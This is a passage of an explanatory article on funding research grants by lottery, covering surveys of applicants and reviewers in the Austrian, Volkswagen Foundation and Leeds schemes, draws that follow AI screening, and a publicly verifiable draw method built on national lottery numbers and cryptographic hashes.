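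A lottery is hard to justify to the strongest applicants. In the Australian analysis, about two in five of the funded grants would have won no matter which reviewers had read them. An equal draw could deny such applicants grants they would otherwise have won. Funding them outright would protect them, but it would bring back automatic awards, which applicants can win by gaming the system.

A lottery does less harm to applicants who lose the draw if they can reapply. The Austrian programme lets them resubmit in the next call, while applicants who never reached the pool must skip that call. Of the survey respondents who resubmitted after losing the draw, 17% sent exactly the same proposal and another 24% made only superficial changes. Those who resubmitted had still lost a year, which matters most to researchers on short contracts.

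### What applicants and panels accept

Most surveys find that winners like lotteries more than losers do. In Austria, 81% of award holders considered the draw acceptable for the 1000 Ideas programme, compared with 57% of unsuccessful applicants. More than nine in ten applicants fail, so the second figure is closer to the view of applicants overall. About half of each group associated the draw with a greater risk of funding poor projects. Hiding applicants' names was more popular, with support from 97% of award holders and 85% of unsuccessful applicants. In New Zealand, support for the draw in the Explorer Grants was similarly higher among winners than losers.

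Among the Austrian applicants, only 60% of award holders and 48% of unsuccessful applicants said they knew about the lottery when they applied. FWF plans to keep the option of a draw if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allows.

The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, according to DORA, and jury members who had doubts at first all came to favour the procedure. In the survey of its grant holders, 92% thought the procedure promoted equal opportunities, but they had all won funding. Dagmar Simon, one of the researchers who studied the scheme, said the Foundation's high reputation was the main reason nobody looked down on a grant won by lot. A smaller funder might not have had the same reception.

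A trial at the University of Leeds went less smoothly. In 2023, the university used a draw to distribute part of an internal fund for improving research culture. Davies and Ingram report in *Sceptics and champions* that six applications passed five of the six quality criteria and entered the draw, although there was money for only one. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, four, including two who had won funding, were not at all convinced by the reasons for the lottery. Three said it had made them less keen to apply.

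Reviewers were more favourable, although one found it "really dissatisfying and wrong" that the proposals they rated highest had lost to others that were merely good enough. Several also disliked answering yes or no to each criterion. One reviewer who was unsure about a score hoped the draw would still give the application a chance. Reviewers who think this way might let more doubtful proposals into the pool.

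In all these schemes, people judged the applications before the draw, and applicants treated that as a condition of their support. Most of the Volkswagen grant holders considered the jury's review crucial. In Austria, many respondents accepted randomisation only among applications that had passed a clear quality threshold, and interviewees agreed that it should never replace expert assessment. Their answers don't show how applicants would react to a draw after AI screening.

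A draw could make AI scoring more acceptable because tiny differences in score would no longer decide who wins. It would not help an applicant whom the AI had kept out of the pool, the complaint that led CRANE to promise a reassessment. Applicants may also feel that no person has taken responsibility for the decision at any stage. At Leeds, one applicant asked how the randomisation "model" had been trained and how biased it might be, although the draw used only a short script that put six numbers in random order. Such questions would be much more justified about an AI judge, so a funder should explain the screen and the draw separately.

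### A draw that anyone can check

Lotteries have long been used as a defence against corruption, though they only work as one if nobody can rig the draw. DORA cites ancient Athens, which filled political offices by lot to prevent bribery, and Venice, which used lots in electing its doges to limit the influence of wealthy clans.

The Volkswagen Foundation used a real drum, with its legal adviser supervising, and the Austrian board draws sealed letters. People in the room can see that such a draw is fair, but applicants have to trust them. A draw on a private computer is easier to rig, because staff can repeat it until they like the result. If a favoured applicant has a 25% chance in each draw, five secret attempts give a 76% chance that at least one will select that applicant.

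The Leeds team checked the gender, race, disability and career stage of the winners after the draw, and its protocol allowed a second draw if the first had happened to favour a privileged group. The team didn't need one, but an outsider could not have told whether a second draw was held for that reason or to help a colleague.

A funder can remove the need for trust by committing itself before anyone knows the random numbers:

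1. It publishes a list of the applications in the pool, with codes in place of names, and privately tells each applicant their own code.
2. It publishes the number of awards and the exact formula for choosing the winners.
3. It names a future public event that it can't control, such as a particular national lottery draw the following week.
4. After that event, it puts the winning lottery numbers into the formula and announces the result.

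The formula could join each application's code to the lottery numbers and put the combination through a cryptographic hash function. The function always turns the same text into the same long number, but nobody can predict that number without running the function. The applications with the smallest results would win. Anyone with the list and the lottery numbers could repeat the calculation.

The funder has to fix the codes and the list of applications before the lottery numbers are known. Otherwise it could keep changing the codes or the list until the formula gave the result it wanted. It also has to name a single event in advance, or it could wait for a draw that suited it. A funder that wanted a safeguard like the one at Leeds could publish in advance the exact condition for a second draw and the event that would supply the new numbers.

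The same method can handle unequal chances, as in the Clipped Linear Lottery. The funder lays the applications' selection probabilities end to end along a line, in the published order. The line's total length equals the number of awards. A random starting point between 0 and 1 picks the first winner, and each further step of 1 picks another. But publishing the probabilities would reveal much about the scores and so help applicants learn what the AI judge rewards. With equal chances, the list reveals only which applications entered the pool.

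A verifiable draw does not show whether the applications in it qualified fairly. A funder could still admit a favourite that scored below the threshold, and a gamed application would receive a valid code. An independent auditor could check the list of codes against the confidential scores and confirm that every code belongs to a real application.

Publishing the list also affects privacy. The Austrian programme doesn't tell winners whether the jury or the draw chose them, so no winner has to admit to winning by luck. With a published list, each winner could work this out from their own code, but nobody else could unless the winner disclosed it.
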